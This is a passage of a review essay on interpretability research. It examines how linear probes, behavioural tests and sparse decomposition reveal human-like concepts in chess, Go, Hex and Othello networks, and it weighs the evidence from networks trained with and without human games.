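Because DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's parameters, outside researchers could not repeat the measurements directly. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated some of them on a public series of Leela Chess Zero networks with the same 20-block design. They probed 12 checkpoints for eight concepts, including check, material advantage, doubled pawns (two pawns of one colour on the same file) and threats to either queen. They report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. The network learned to represent check first and attacks on the queens soon after,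 and the early layers represented the pawn concepts most strongly. Hammersborg and Strümke could not match the two training runs step by step, so they could compare the order of events but not the timing. Their list leaves out king safety, so the replication covers only fairly concrete concepts.

### When the queen can be taken

McGrath and colleagues also examined the errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network, where it was most accurate. They picked out the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

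When Black's queen has just taken White's queen and White can take back, the game may be level. But Black is temporarily a queen ahead, and Stockfish's evaluation function, applied to that position alone, gives Black a huge advantage.

The researchers attribute this to how the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation. Stockfish's search continues until an exchange is over, so its evaluation function seldom has to assess a position halfway through one. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, leaving the network to evaluate that position. The network therefore benefits if its evaluation anticipates a little of what comes next, and the probe, which uses only the network's activations, picks up some of that information.

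This is a hypothesis based on a dozen positions, but it fits the other results. If the network replaces the count of pieces on the board with something closer to the count after imminent captures, that would also help explain why material becomes harder to decode in the later layers. Human players do this too, and don't consider White a queen down in the middle of a trade if they see the recapture. In this case, the probe's score falls short of 1 partly because Stockfish's label measures material more crudely than the network does.

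### Which concepts predict the value output

Probes relate concepts to the network's activations but not to its verdict on the position. For that, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value output *v* from the concepts alone, using

$$\hat v=\tanh\big(w_1c_1+w_2c_2+\dots+w_Nc_N+b\big)$$

where each *c* is a concept's value, each *w* is a fitted weight and *b* is a constant. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1, as AlphaZero's own value output does.

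The first version used only piece counts. Each *c* was the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens, in positions where at least one of these differed. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.2 for a pawn and 1.0 for a rook. Being a pawn up then gives a predicted value of about 0.20, and being a rook up gives 0.76. Dividing the rook's weight by the pawn's makes a rook worth five pawns, its textbook value. In the experiment, the weights, averaged over three training runs, drifted during training and settled close to the conventional piece values after 128,000 steps.

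AlphaZero had to learn these values from results, as people presumably did, so the shared task is enough to explain the match.

The second version used six of Stockfish's broader concepts: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Stockfish scores these on different scales, so the researchers divided each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. At the start of training, none of the weights differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space did by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did only after 8,000 steps, and they grew little until about 32,000, around when probes began to decode these concepts well.

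ChessBase calls this order surprisingly human-like in an article on the study that includes comments from two of its lead authors. Beginners count pieces first and learn subtler matters later, and in AlphaZero too the weight on material fell again as king safety and other concepts gained importance. This resemblance has a fairly ordinary explanation. A large lead in material predicts the result even when both players are weak, so it is the easiest thing to learn from a record of wins and losses. An exposed king matters only if the opponent knows how to attack it. In self-play the opponent is the network itself, so king safety probably could not predict results until the network had learned to attack.

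### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Probes could decode imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers, but the network may not use it. Its weight in predicting the value output rose only slightly, around 32,000 training steps, and then returned almost to zero. Probes also failed to find it in the last layer, from which the network computes its policy and value outputs. McGrath and colleagues consider this consistent with imbalance having no direct role in the evaluation.

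Experiments on language show that a probe can decode a property from a network even when that property is no help in the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw sentences in various tenses, while others saw only the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. A probe for tense was right 82.9% of the time on one of the ordinary networks and 82.8% on its past-tense counterpart, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word representations. When the networks started from random ones instead, accuracy fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still about the same for both kinds of network.

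They then tried a task with almost no structure. The network received two strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and had to decide whether both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* into half of the strings, at a random place after the first letter. The *c* had no bearing on the task, but a probe could detect its presence with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller internal representations retained less of this information.

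Each of AlphaZero's layers is more than twice the size of the input, so there is plenty of room for information that serves no purpose. If information is already in the input, like a letter in a string, the network only has to preserve it. But something in training must have led the network to compute a mate threat, or something close to it, because the input does not contain one. Incidental encoding is therefore a good explanation for a decodable piece count but a less plausible one for a decodable mate threat.

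McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. They avoided causal methods because these would have required assuming a diagram of how the concepts influence one another inside the network, which might have been wrong. Regression on the value output also shows only correlation.

Belinkov reviews two experiments that intervened on the activations of language models, with conflicting results. In one, researchers used a probe for grammatical number to adjust the activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. In the other, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech, and some properties that had been easy to decode mattered little for the model's predictions. So models use some decodable concepts and not others, and each case needs its own test.

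### Look-alike concepts

A probe can also succeed by detecting a different concept that correlates with the intended one. Suppose that, in ordinary games, the number of pawns in front of the king has a correlation of 0.9 with Stockfish's king-safety score. A king-safety probe could then reach an *r*² of 0.9², or 0.81, which is higher than 0.75, on a network that represents only the pawn count.

The raw-input control can detect similar concepts that are easy to read from the board, such as a simple pawn count, but not those the network has to compute, such as the number of enemy pieces that could reach the king in two moves. McGrath and colleagues correctly argue that their controls tie any change in score to a change in the network's representations, but this leaves open which related concept the network is representing. As another safeguard, they measure well over 100 concepts in the same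 way, so they can see whether the scores for related concepts rise and fall together.

*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a language model has seen test questions in training. Besides random labels, it compares the probes with a stricter baseline, the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of examples. For mate threats, this would mean training a strong classifier on features such as the number of pieces left and the pawns around the king, then measuring how much the probe adds. The most direct test would use positions that separate the concept from these surface features, such as one where the king is about to be mated even though all its pawns are in place.

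An example from Hammersborg and Strümke shows how strong the regularities of normal chess can be. They trained a network to imitate a Leela-style player's move probabilities while a second network hid as many pieces from it as possible. In one mate-in-one puzzle, the system gave relatively low importance to the king about to be mated. They suspect that the system could infer the king's position from the rook beside it, because the two often stand together after castling. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its importance went up.

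### Human labels and human games

The tests were also tilted towards people in two ways. Programmers had written the labels, and the positions came from human games.

Stockfish's labels are particular formulas that don't always match what a player means by the words. The study's list of concepts describes king safety only as "a complex concept related to king safety." If a probe predicts Stockfish's king safety score imperfectly, the network may lack the concept, or it may have a version that differs from Stockfish's formula. As AlphaZero became stronger, probes predicted Stockfish's threats score less accurately, but *r*² alone cannot show whether the network stopped representing threats or came to assess them better than Stockfish 8 did.

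McGrath and colleagues say they chose Stockfish 8 so that readers could connect their results with earlier published observations of AlphaZero. Their own 116 concepts also leave little room for disagreement, for example about whether a king is in check. But people had to choose every concept in advance, and Belinkov points out that such choices can bias the conclusions. Chess is also unusual in having decades of engine code to borrow from, and *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, questions whether the approach will extend easily to fuzzier domains where nobody can write reliable code for a concept.

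The choice of positions matters because correlations between concepts depend on the games. People usually castle early and keep pawns in front of the king, so several aspects of king safety go together in human games but might not in self-play. McGrath and colleagues wanted naturally occurring positions, and human games are where human concepts are supposed to apply. But if a concept could be decoded only from human games, the network probably did not rely on it while learning. Fitting the same probes on human games and testing them on self-play games would test directly whether the probes also work there. Belinkov notes that the effect of the probing dataset has received little study in language research too.

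### How high is high enough?

No particular value of *r*² establishes that a network has a concept. Belinkov makes the same point about accuracy and recommends comparing it with both a lower and an upper bound. The controls provide the lower bound. In chess, the upper bound is an *r*² of 1, because Stockfish gives a position the same score every time and a perfect record of its evaluation would match every label. Inconsistent labels therefore cannot explain a score of 0.75. The shortfall must come from the probe or from a difference between the network's representation and Stockfish's.

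Because there is no threshold for *r*², McGrath and colleagues rely on whether it rises with depth and training, whatever level it finally reaches. This is a sound way to tell whether training produced something related to the concept. It does not settle whether the network has the whole concept or only a useful part of it, which is the point of difference between the natural abstraction view and the fractured-understanding view.

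Low scores are also hard to interpret. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that failing to find a property can be more meaningful than finding one, since a network can hardly rely on information it doesn't have. But *Excess Separability* argues, in line with Belinkov's survey, that a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that layer. The second position seems right for AlphaZero, because the probes were deliberately simple.

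The penalty on weights is another reason for caution. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probes can miss concepts that are spread over the board. For example, one concept might equal a single activation, while another is an equally weighted sum of 64 independent activations, one for each square. Both are perfectly linear and have the same overall variation, but the first needs one weight of 1 and the second needs 64 weights of 0.125. The penalty here pulls every weight towards zero by λ/2. If λ is 0.05, the probes reach an *r*² of 0.999 and 0.96. If λ is 0.25, the first still reaches 0.98, but all 64 weights of the second fall to 0, and so does its *r*².

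The researchers guard against this by choosing the λ that works best on held-out positions, which should rule out a penalty as damaging as 0.25 in the example. Some bias toward concentrated concepts will remain. Pawn structure is spread over the board, so the low scores for many pawn concepts may partly result from the probe. Averaging the activations over groups of squares before fitting the probe would help show whether AlphaZero really lacks those concepts.

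## Probing for concepts in Go and Hex

McGrath and colleagues could borrow many of their labels from Stockfish, but nobody has written formulas for many Go concepts. For example, a move is *sente* if the opponent has to answer it nearby, and whether they have to depends on what both sides could gain elsewhere on the board. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) therefore takes its labels from what people wrote about positions. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studies the simpler game of Hex, where a script can generate boards with or without a given pattern. It also tests whether the agent plays the pattern correctly.

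### Labels from Go commentary

From 1994 to 2016, members of the Go Teaching Ladder could submit their games for review by stronger volunteers. Tomlin and colleagues collected about 10,000 of these reviewed games. The 9,524 games on the full 19-by-19 board had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

For each comment, the researchers recorded which of 30 common Go terms and 60 control words, such as "the", "good" and "hope", it contained. Half of the control words were the most frequent words in the comments, and the other half were about as frequent as the Go terms. If a probe could predict "hope" as well as "joseki", its success would have little to do with Go.

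They also wrote rules to detect four patterns directly from the board:

- **wall:** four or more stones of one colour in a line
- **eye:** an empty area that stones of one colour completely surround
- **cut:** a move that stops the opponent from connecting two groups
- **ladder:** a move that starts or continues a ladder

The ladder rule checks only whether a group with one liberty would have exactly two after the move. It does not determine whether the group is eventually captured, so a probe may predict this label without detecting whether the ladder works. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* studies how Leela Zero reads ladders.

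The researchers probed ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play, and a second network that learned by imitation from 228,000 games and reached a good amateur level on a public Go server. They fitted a separate linear probe for each word at every layer of each network, and on the raw board.

Any given term is missing from most comments, so a probe that always answered "absent" would usually be right. The study therefore evaluates probes by AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains the term than to a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

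| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | established corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Atari | threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
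| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

As a group, the Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words. The highest-scoring control word, "opponents", scored 0.89 on ELF, higher than every Go term except "pincer". Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words correlate with particular Go concepts.

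The four patterns were much easier to predict than the terms, with an average AUC on ELF of 0.98 for the patterns and 0.70 for the terms. Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to predict. The patterns were most decodable in the early layers of both networks, as expected for features that simple rules can detect. The terms were most decodable in the middle to late layers, which Tomlin and colleagues take as a sign that the networks encode abstractions similar to those in the comments.

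The researchers report that the terms were significantly easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy of it, but they give no such comparison for ELF, the self-play network. The evidence that ELF's training mattered is that the terms were easier to predict from its later layers than from its input, but an untrained network might also show some of this improvement.

### What a commentator's choice of word measures

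Reviewers comment on what seems worth telling the player, so their comments are imperfect labels for what is on the board. They often leave an atari or an eye unmentioned because everyone can see it, and they mention things that never happened in the game. An AUC of 0.73 for "atari" therefore doesn't mean that ELF has trouble detecting when stones are about to be captured.

Other words may be easy to predict for reasons mostly unrelated to the concept. Suppose reviewers spread their comments evenly over games of 200 moves and use the word "fuseki" only in the first 40. A random position from those 40 moves comes before about 90% of the other positions, so a probe that only counted stones would score about 0.90, higher than ELF's 0.84. A count of stones is a weighted sum of the raw board. Pincers and joseki also occur mostly in the opening, so some of the highest scores in the table may be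 among the least informative.

Belinkov's advice to compare a score with a lower and an upper bound would help here. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines two such bounds, a floor that simple inputs already reach and a ceiling that the full input could reach, into the share of the gap that a probe recovers:

$$U=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

If simple features such as stone count could predict "atari" with an AUC of 0.65, and the best possible predictor reached 0.80, then ELF's 0.73 would be about halfway between them. If those two AUCs were instead 0.55 and 0.75, ELF's 0.73 would be 90% of the way from the lower to the higher.

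In one of Garg's experiments, small networks estimated an average effect from several noisy studies. When the data became less informative, a probe's *r*² for an important intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling on *r*² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. So the drop did not mean that the networks' representation had got worse.

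Tomlin and colleagues likewise attribute much of the gap between patterns and terms to noise in the comments. Having two reviewers comment on the same positions would help test this, because if one reviewer's words are a poor guide to the other's, no probe could be expected to predict them well. Noisy comments can't explain why a term's score peaks deep in the network, though, because the term's floor and ceiling are the same at every layer.

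The two networks' scores also have a correlation of 0.97 across words. Some of this agreement must come from the words themselves, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that imitation and self-play lead to the same concepts. "Up" is hard to predict from any network because it has everyday meanings, and "fuseki" is easy to predict from anything that encodes the stage of the game.

The differences between the networks are small but puzzling. "Atari" and "eye" both depend on liberties, and they were easier to predict from ELF even though only the imitation network's input marks how many liberties stones have. Tomlin and colleagues mention the different inputs and ELF's greater strength as possible causes of such differences, but based on the inputs alone, we would expect these two words to be easier to predict from the imitation network.

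A stricter test would change the board just enough that the term no longer applies. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of a single stone, so that the same move is atari in one and not in the other. They tested a Go language model that they had tuned on the commentary collected by Tomlin and colleagues, with added rule-based labels. It judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it called the move atari both times. This model did not learn by self-play, so the result is not evidence about ELF's concepts. But a probe fitted to comments could also mistake positions that merely look like atari for atari, and these pairs would expose that error.

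### Hex and its patterns

Hex is played on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Two players take turns filling a cell with their own colour, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges with an unbroken chain. There are no captures and no draws.

The basic pattern is the bridge, in which two stones of the same colour do not touch but share two empty neighbours. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

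Lovering and colleagues took nine such concepts from human writing about Hex. The bridge and three larger patterns, the crescent, trapezoid and span, connect stones in the interior of the board. Edge patterns guarantee a connection from one cell to the edge. Hex has ladders too, in which a bottleneck favours the defender and an escape lets the attacker break through. The last two concepts, dead and captured cells, are about where not to play. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, and a player can make a captured cell dead.

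The agent was the strongest that Jones (2021) had trained with AlphaZero's method on a 9-by-9 board. Its network has eight layers of 512 numbers, and its search examines 64 positions per move. Playing Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program with hand-coded knowledge of Hex.

In the chess and Go networks, such as AlphaZero's, the convolutional layers have the geometry of the board built in. The Hex network instead receives the cells as a plain list, with nothing to indicate which ones touch. To see whether it had learned which cells were neighbours, the researchers compared the first layer's weights for different cells. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. The shared-encoding explanation is therefore weaker here than in chess, because the agent had to learn even the layout of the board from play.

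### Probes on generated boards

To make a board that contains a bridge, the researchers placed the pattern at a random position on an empty board and scattered enemy stones around it. For a board without one, they kept the same number of stones but moved those in the pattern to random cells, so a probe cannot succeed by counting stones. They generated 2,500 boards for each concept, all with exact labels.

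They also made two versions of the patterns. In the short-term version, the pattern already reaches the player's edges, so using it correctly wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern doesn't reach them and may help only later.

As a control, the researchers moved every cell to a random new place, using the same rearrangement for every board. The shuffled boards contain all the original information, but stones that used to touch are scattered, so the patterns mean nothing in Hex. The researchers fitted new probes on these boards and, like Hewitt and Liang, subtracted the control accuracy from the real accuracy to get a measure called selectivity.

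This control is stronger than the random labels in the chess study. It also largely makes up for the lack of an untrained network, because a network with random weights and no built-in geometry would treat real and shuffled boards alike. However, shuffled boards may be less like the positions the network trained on, which could make its activations less informative and inflate the difference.

Selectivity was high for most concepts, somewhat lower for long-term versions than for short-term ones, and lower still for dead and captured cells. Probes detected bottlenecks and escapes easily even on shuffled boards, perhaps because these patterns occur along the edges and have few possible arrangements. Detecting these two patterns is therefore weak evidence that the network represents them.

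Long-term concepts were most decodable in the middle layers and short-term ones in the final layers. Smaller networks, with two and four layers, showed the same order. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term patterns may appear late because recognising them means checking that a chain reaches both edges, which may take more layers, or because they are directly relevant to the next move.

### Whether the agent plays the pattern

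A concept can be decodable without affecting play, so the researchers also tested behaviour. For each concept, they built 100 boards on which one side threatens to break the pattern and the other loses unless it replies correctly. In a bridge test, White fills one of the bridge's two empty cells and Black must fill the other. For dead and captured cells, they let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it filled any of them.

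By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for connecting patterns. These tests use artificial boards, so its success is not limited to positions that self-play tends to produce. But an agent might pass all of them just by blocking an opponent who is about to complete a winning chain. Lovering and colleagues note, as evidence against this explanation, that the agent's performance differed between patterns.

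The agent could also pass the tests without relying on the representation a probe found. The researchers did not test whether it misplays a bridge when the network fails to represent one, or change the activations to see how its play is affected. They showed that the concepts are decodable from the network and that the agent plays well where they apply, but not that the network uses them.

Dead cells were the exception, as the agent still made pointless moves in about a quarter of the tests at the end of training. Probes also did less well on these concepts, so the network may represent them poorly. But Lovering and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's training rewards winning, regardless of how quickly. In one game they examined, the agent preferred a move that prolonged the game over one that won immediately, because the search gave both a value above 0.98.

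An agent that is winning by a wide margin can waste a move and still win. A fairer test would use only positions where filling the dead cell loses the game. Until someone runs that test, it is hard to tell whether the agent lacks the concept or does not need it in these positions. The second possibility would fit the shared-task explanation, since the agent's training did not give it the reason people have to avoid pointless moves.

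### Does search or the network come first?

In Hex, AlphaZero's search mostly showed concepts before its network did. In principle, the network could instead have learned first that bridges predict wins and then guided the search towards them. The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training, and its pass rate rose earlier with search than with the policy output alone. On most concepts, behaviour also began to improve before probe accuracy did. Test pass rates and probe accuracy both levelled off near the end of training.

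This makes sense because the policy output learns from the search. When White breaks into a bridge, a short search can find Black's winning reply, even if the policy output gave that reply a low probability.

However, the correct move's score had begun to stand out from the average before the agent passed many tests. Lovering and colleagues call this early sign of learning "pre-conceptual" information. It was not simply knowledge of which cells touch, because that knowledge appeared only after the agent's behaviour had started to improve.

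The behavioural tests also favour search, because each pattern is already connected to the edges and the game is nearly over. A search of 64 positions can find a win a few moves away, but it cannot follow a long-term plan to the end of the game. The result therefore shows that search finds short tactical sequences before the network learns them. The network might well learn a concept like influence in Go before search can find it.

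*Where, When & Which Concepts Does AlphaZero Learn?* (Forde and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper by the same five researchers, also combined probes with behavioural tests in Hex. It belongs to the same line of work, so it should not count as an independent replication.

### Evidence from three games

Each source of labels has different weaknesses. Stockfish's programmers picked concepts that help a program win. Go reviewers had no such aim, but their words are noisy and partly reflect the stage of the game. The Hex labels are exact, but they describe boards that might never occur in play. These different flaws are unlikely to have all produced the same false result. Together, the studies are good evidence that self-play networks compute some human concepts that are not easy to read from the board. The evidence is strongest in chess and Hex, where the controls are better.

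Concepts also follow a roughly similar order across network layers in all three games. Simple patterns in Go are most decodable in early layers, while a mate threat in chess and a winning connection in Hex become easier to decode towards the last layers. Lovering and colleagues see the division they found in Hex in the chess results too, where the layers that best encode being in check are higher than those that best encode imbalance. Perhaps some concepts appear later because they take more computation, but none of the studies separates this explanation from the effect of how soon a concept matters in the game.

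Probing has not shown, in any of the three games, how much of what a network has learned these concepts cover. The nine patterns in Hex could be most of what the agent learned or a small part of it. Some later studies start from the network rather than from human concepts. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks KataGo's value output into interactions between stones, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) extracts features from Leela Chess Zero by sparse decomposition, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. Linear probes also remain in use. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies them to an agent that plays Sokoban, a single-player box-pushing puzzle.

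## Comparing networks trained with and without human games

Self-play networks compute mate threats in chess and bridges in Hex, so a network can form these concepts without human games. Human games might still change how a network represents the concepts, and testing this requires comparing networks trained with and without them. Tomlin and colleagues probed two Go networks, only one of which had learned from human games, and the probes' scores for each word were nearly the same on both. But the networks also differed in their inputs and playing strength, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human games.

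Other comparisons have similar complications. A network that plays better than any human may still contain human knowledge, and a network can learn without either human games or self-play.

| Network | Game | What it learned from | Human play in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | Its own self-play games | None |
| AlphaGo Zero's imitation-trained twin | Go | Amateur games from the online server KGS | All of it |
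| AlphaGo Master | Go | Human games, then self-play | At the start |
| Maia-3 | Chess | Fast games on the website Lichess, January 2023 to July 2025 | All of it |
| Leela-CF | Chess | Self-play games by another Leela Chess Zero network | None |
| Stockfish 14.1's network | Chess | Evaluations by chess engines | Possibly indirect |
| A transformer that plays without search | Chess | The judgements of a stronger program | Possibly indirect |
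| Othello-GPT, first version | Othello | Random legal games | None |
| Othello-GPT, second version | Othello | Championship games | All of it |

### AlphaGo Zero and its twin

Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero to predict the moves and results of KGS games. They then tested both kinds of network on professional games from a separate collection.

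| | Imitation | Self-play, same size | Self-play, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice matches the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The error is the average of (*z* − *v*)²/4, so a network that called every game even would score 0.25.

The imitation network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because the self-play network chose the professional's move about half the time without ever having seen a human game, only five percentage points less often than the imitation network. A larger self-play network, which trained for much longer, matched professionals slightly more often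 than the smaller one, so greater strength did not make its moves less like theirs.

The paper's main text says that the imitation network was better at predicting who won the professional games, but its table of errors shows the opposite. If the table is right, the self-play network learned more about predicting the winners of human games than the network trained on such games did. However, the imitation network's training loss gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight, to stop the network from memorising them, and this may have made its predictions worse.

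Matching human moves is also a loose measure of thinking like a human, because the match can change with a network's design even when the training games stay the same. In another experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same two million self-play games. Merging separate policy and value networks into one slightly reduced the match with professional moves but added about 600 Elo points.

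AlphaGo Master could in principle show whether what a network learns from human games survives later self-play. It used the same architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games. The larger AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, but Master also had handcrafted inputs, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. All these comparisons cover only the networks' outputs.

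### Chess networks that imitate people

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* examines networks that imitate human players at different skill levels, as the Maia networks do. It applies methods from earlier research on superhuman chess networks and finds that human concepts can be decoded from these networks too. Simple concepts are most decodable in early layers, while complex ones emerge later. Many concepts are easier to decode from networks that imitate stronger players.

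McGrath and colleagues found roughly this pattern in AlphaZero, which suggests that the order in which concepts appear across layers depends little on where the games come from. This order is more informative than the mere presence of human concepts in the human-trained networks, which would be expected.

Comparing layers is risky when one network plays much better than the other, though. Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input, so a researcher can make it imitate stronger players without changing its parameters. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating from 700 to 2,500 and measured where the network did the work behind a given move. To do so, Litman removed each attention head in turn (a component that passes information between squares) and recorded how much the move's score changed. If *m*ₗ is the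 total change from the heads in layer *l*, the average depth is

$$\frac{\sum_l l\,m_l}{\sum_l m_l}$$

If layers 2 and 6 mattered equally and no others mattered at all, the average depth would be 4.

The average depth rose by 0.88 layers, in an eight-layer network, for moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and by about half a layer for the same kind of attack by a pawn, bishop or rook. Even blunders moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper, although the network gave them lower probabilities at higher ratings. A difference in depth between a human-trained network and a stronger self-play network could therefore come from the difference in strength.

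Maia-3 also has a counterpart, Leela-CF, trained on games that Leela Chess Zero played against itself. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of transformer for both. Maia-3 predicts human moves, with 57.1% accuracy on a standard test set. Leela-CF was trained to predict the move probabilities produced by Leela Chess Zero's search.

The researchers applied sparse decomposition to two middle layers of an earlier Maia-3 checkpoint and sampled the first 20 features from each. The order of the features is arbitrary, so the sample does not favour clear ones. The published captions cover 38 of the 40 features. Six are labelled "not interpretable" and a seventh is only partly clear. The rest include an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, a king in danger of mate on the back rank, and a vulnerable king in the corner. One caption describes both castling on the queen's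 side and tension between two particular pawns, which seem unrelated.

People could describe most of the sampled features of a network trained on human games. That would be a useful benchmark for Leela-CF, but Monroe and colleagues did not decompose that network. Researchers have separately extracted sparse features from Leela Chess Zero, but a different standard for calling a feature interpretable could easily hide or create a difference between the networks.

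Monroe and colleagues show one attention head from Leela-CF whose built-in bias towards certain squares follows the movements of many pieces early in the game and those of the king late in the game. Human players also learn to bring the king into play in the endgame, but this is a single chosen example.

### Chess networks that learned from engines

Stockfish's network is superhuman when combined with search, but it learned from engine evaluations. If those came from an engine with a handwritten evaluation function, like the one Stockfish used until 2020, the network could have learned human ideas about chess without any human games. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed the network in Stockfish 14.1 for the concepts in Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, using 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero.

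Every concept was easier to decode after the first hidden layer than from the input. Probe accuracy more than quadrupled for a score of how winnable an endgame is. However, king safety and threats generally matched the network poorly.

Pálsson and Björnsson also measured how much each concept helps to predict the final evaluation. They used Shapley values, which average the gain in *r*² from adding a concept to every possible combination of the others. King safety contributed 0.086 to *r*² for the handwritten evaluation but only 0.019 for the network's. The contributions of all 13 concepts add up to 1.0 for the handwritten evaluation, as they should, and to about 0.75 for the network's. Pálsson and Björnsson write that the concepts explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation, which doesn't fit the total of 0.75. Either figure leaves a substantial part unexplained.

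The network does seem to account for king safety. Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the network's evaluation and the handwritten one favoured opposite sides. The handwritten evaluation often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation of the attack was more realistic. They conclude that the network has its own, more effective way of assessing king safety.

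As AlphaZero became stronger, its match with Stockfish's handwritten threats score weakened. Stockfish's own network also departs from the handwritten formulas, even though it didn't learn by self-play. A poor match with a human formula is therefore weak evidence that learning without people produces concepts that humans don't have.

Stockfish's network could also recognise forks and mating attacks without search. AlphaZero has similar abilities, possibly because its network learns to choose moves as well as to evaluate positions. But Stockfish's network has no policy output, so learning to choose moves is not necessary for recognising these patterns.

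In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger claim about alien concepts. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. This network did not learn by self-play either. Monroe and colleagues describe it as distilled from a strong oracle, meaning it learned to copy a stronger program's judgements.

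Lomasov and colleagues probed four of the network's 18 layers for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). With their best method, accuracy on standard chess was around 80–85% for well-defined concepts in layers 2 to 5, but typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. They interpret this as a drift from human-like to alien representations.

The decline is real, but that interpretation goes beyond the evidence. Late layers have to produce an assessment of a move, and they can drop information about the centre once earlier layers have used it. Some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers too. Lomasov and colleagues also did not test whether people could learn what the later layers represent.

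The study also used Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in a random order, so memorised openings don't help. The network plays much worse in this version. The researchers took probes they had fitted on standard chess and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
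| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

In standard chess, accuracy declined smoothly with depth, but in Chess960 it fell sharply in the early layers and then settled at a lower level. For pawn play in the centre, it dropped from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15.

The abstract gives the loss in accuracy from switching to Chess960 as 10–20%. In the results, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three probing methods, averaging 7.6. Each figure is uncertain by several points because there were so few positions, but accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, so there probably is a loss. Part of it could come from the labels, since different experts chose and annotated the two sets of positions.

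Much of each concept's decodability carried over to the unfamiliar positions. This fits a mixture of general concepts and local patterns, much as Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis predicts. Lomasov and colleagues did not test a self-play network on the same positions, so the result is not evidence about self-play in particular.

### Othello-GPT: mine or theirs

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. It received only the names of the squares played so far, without the board or the rules.

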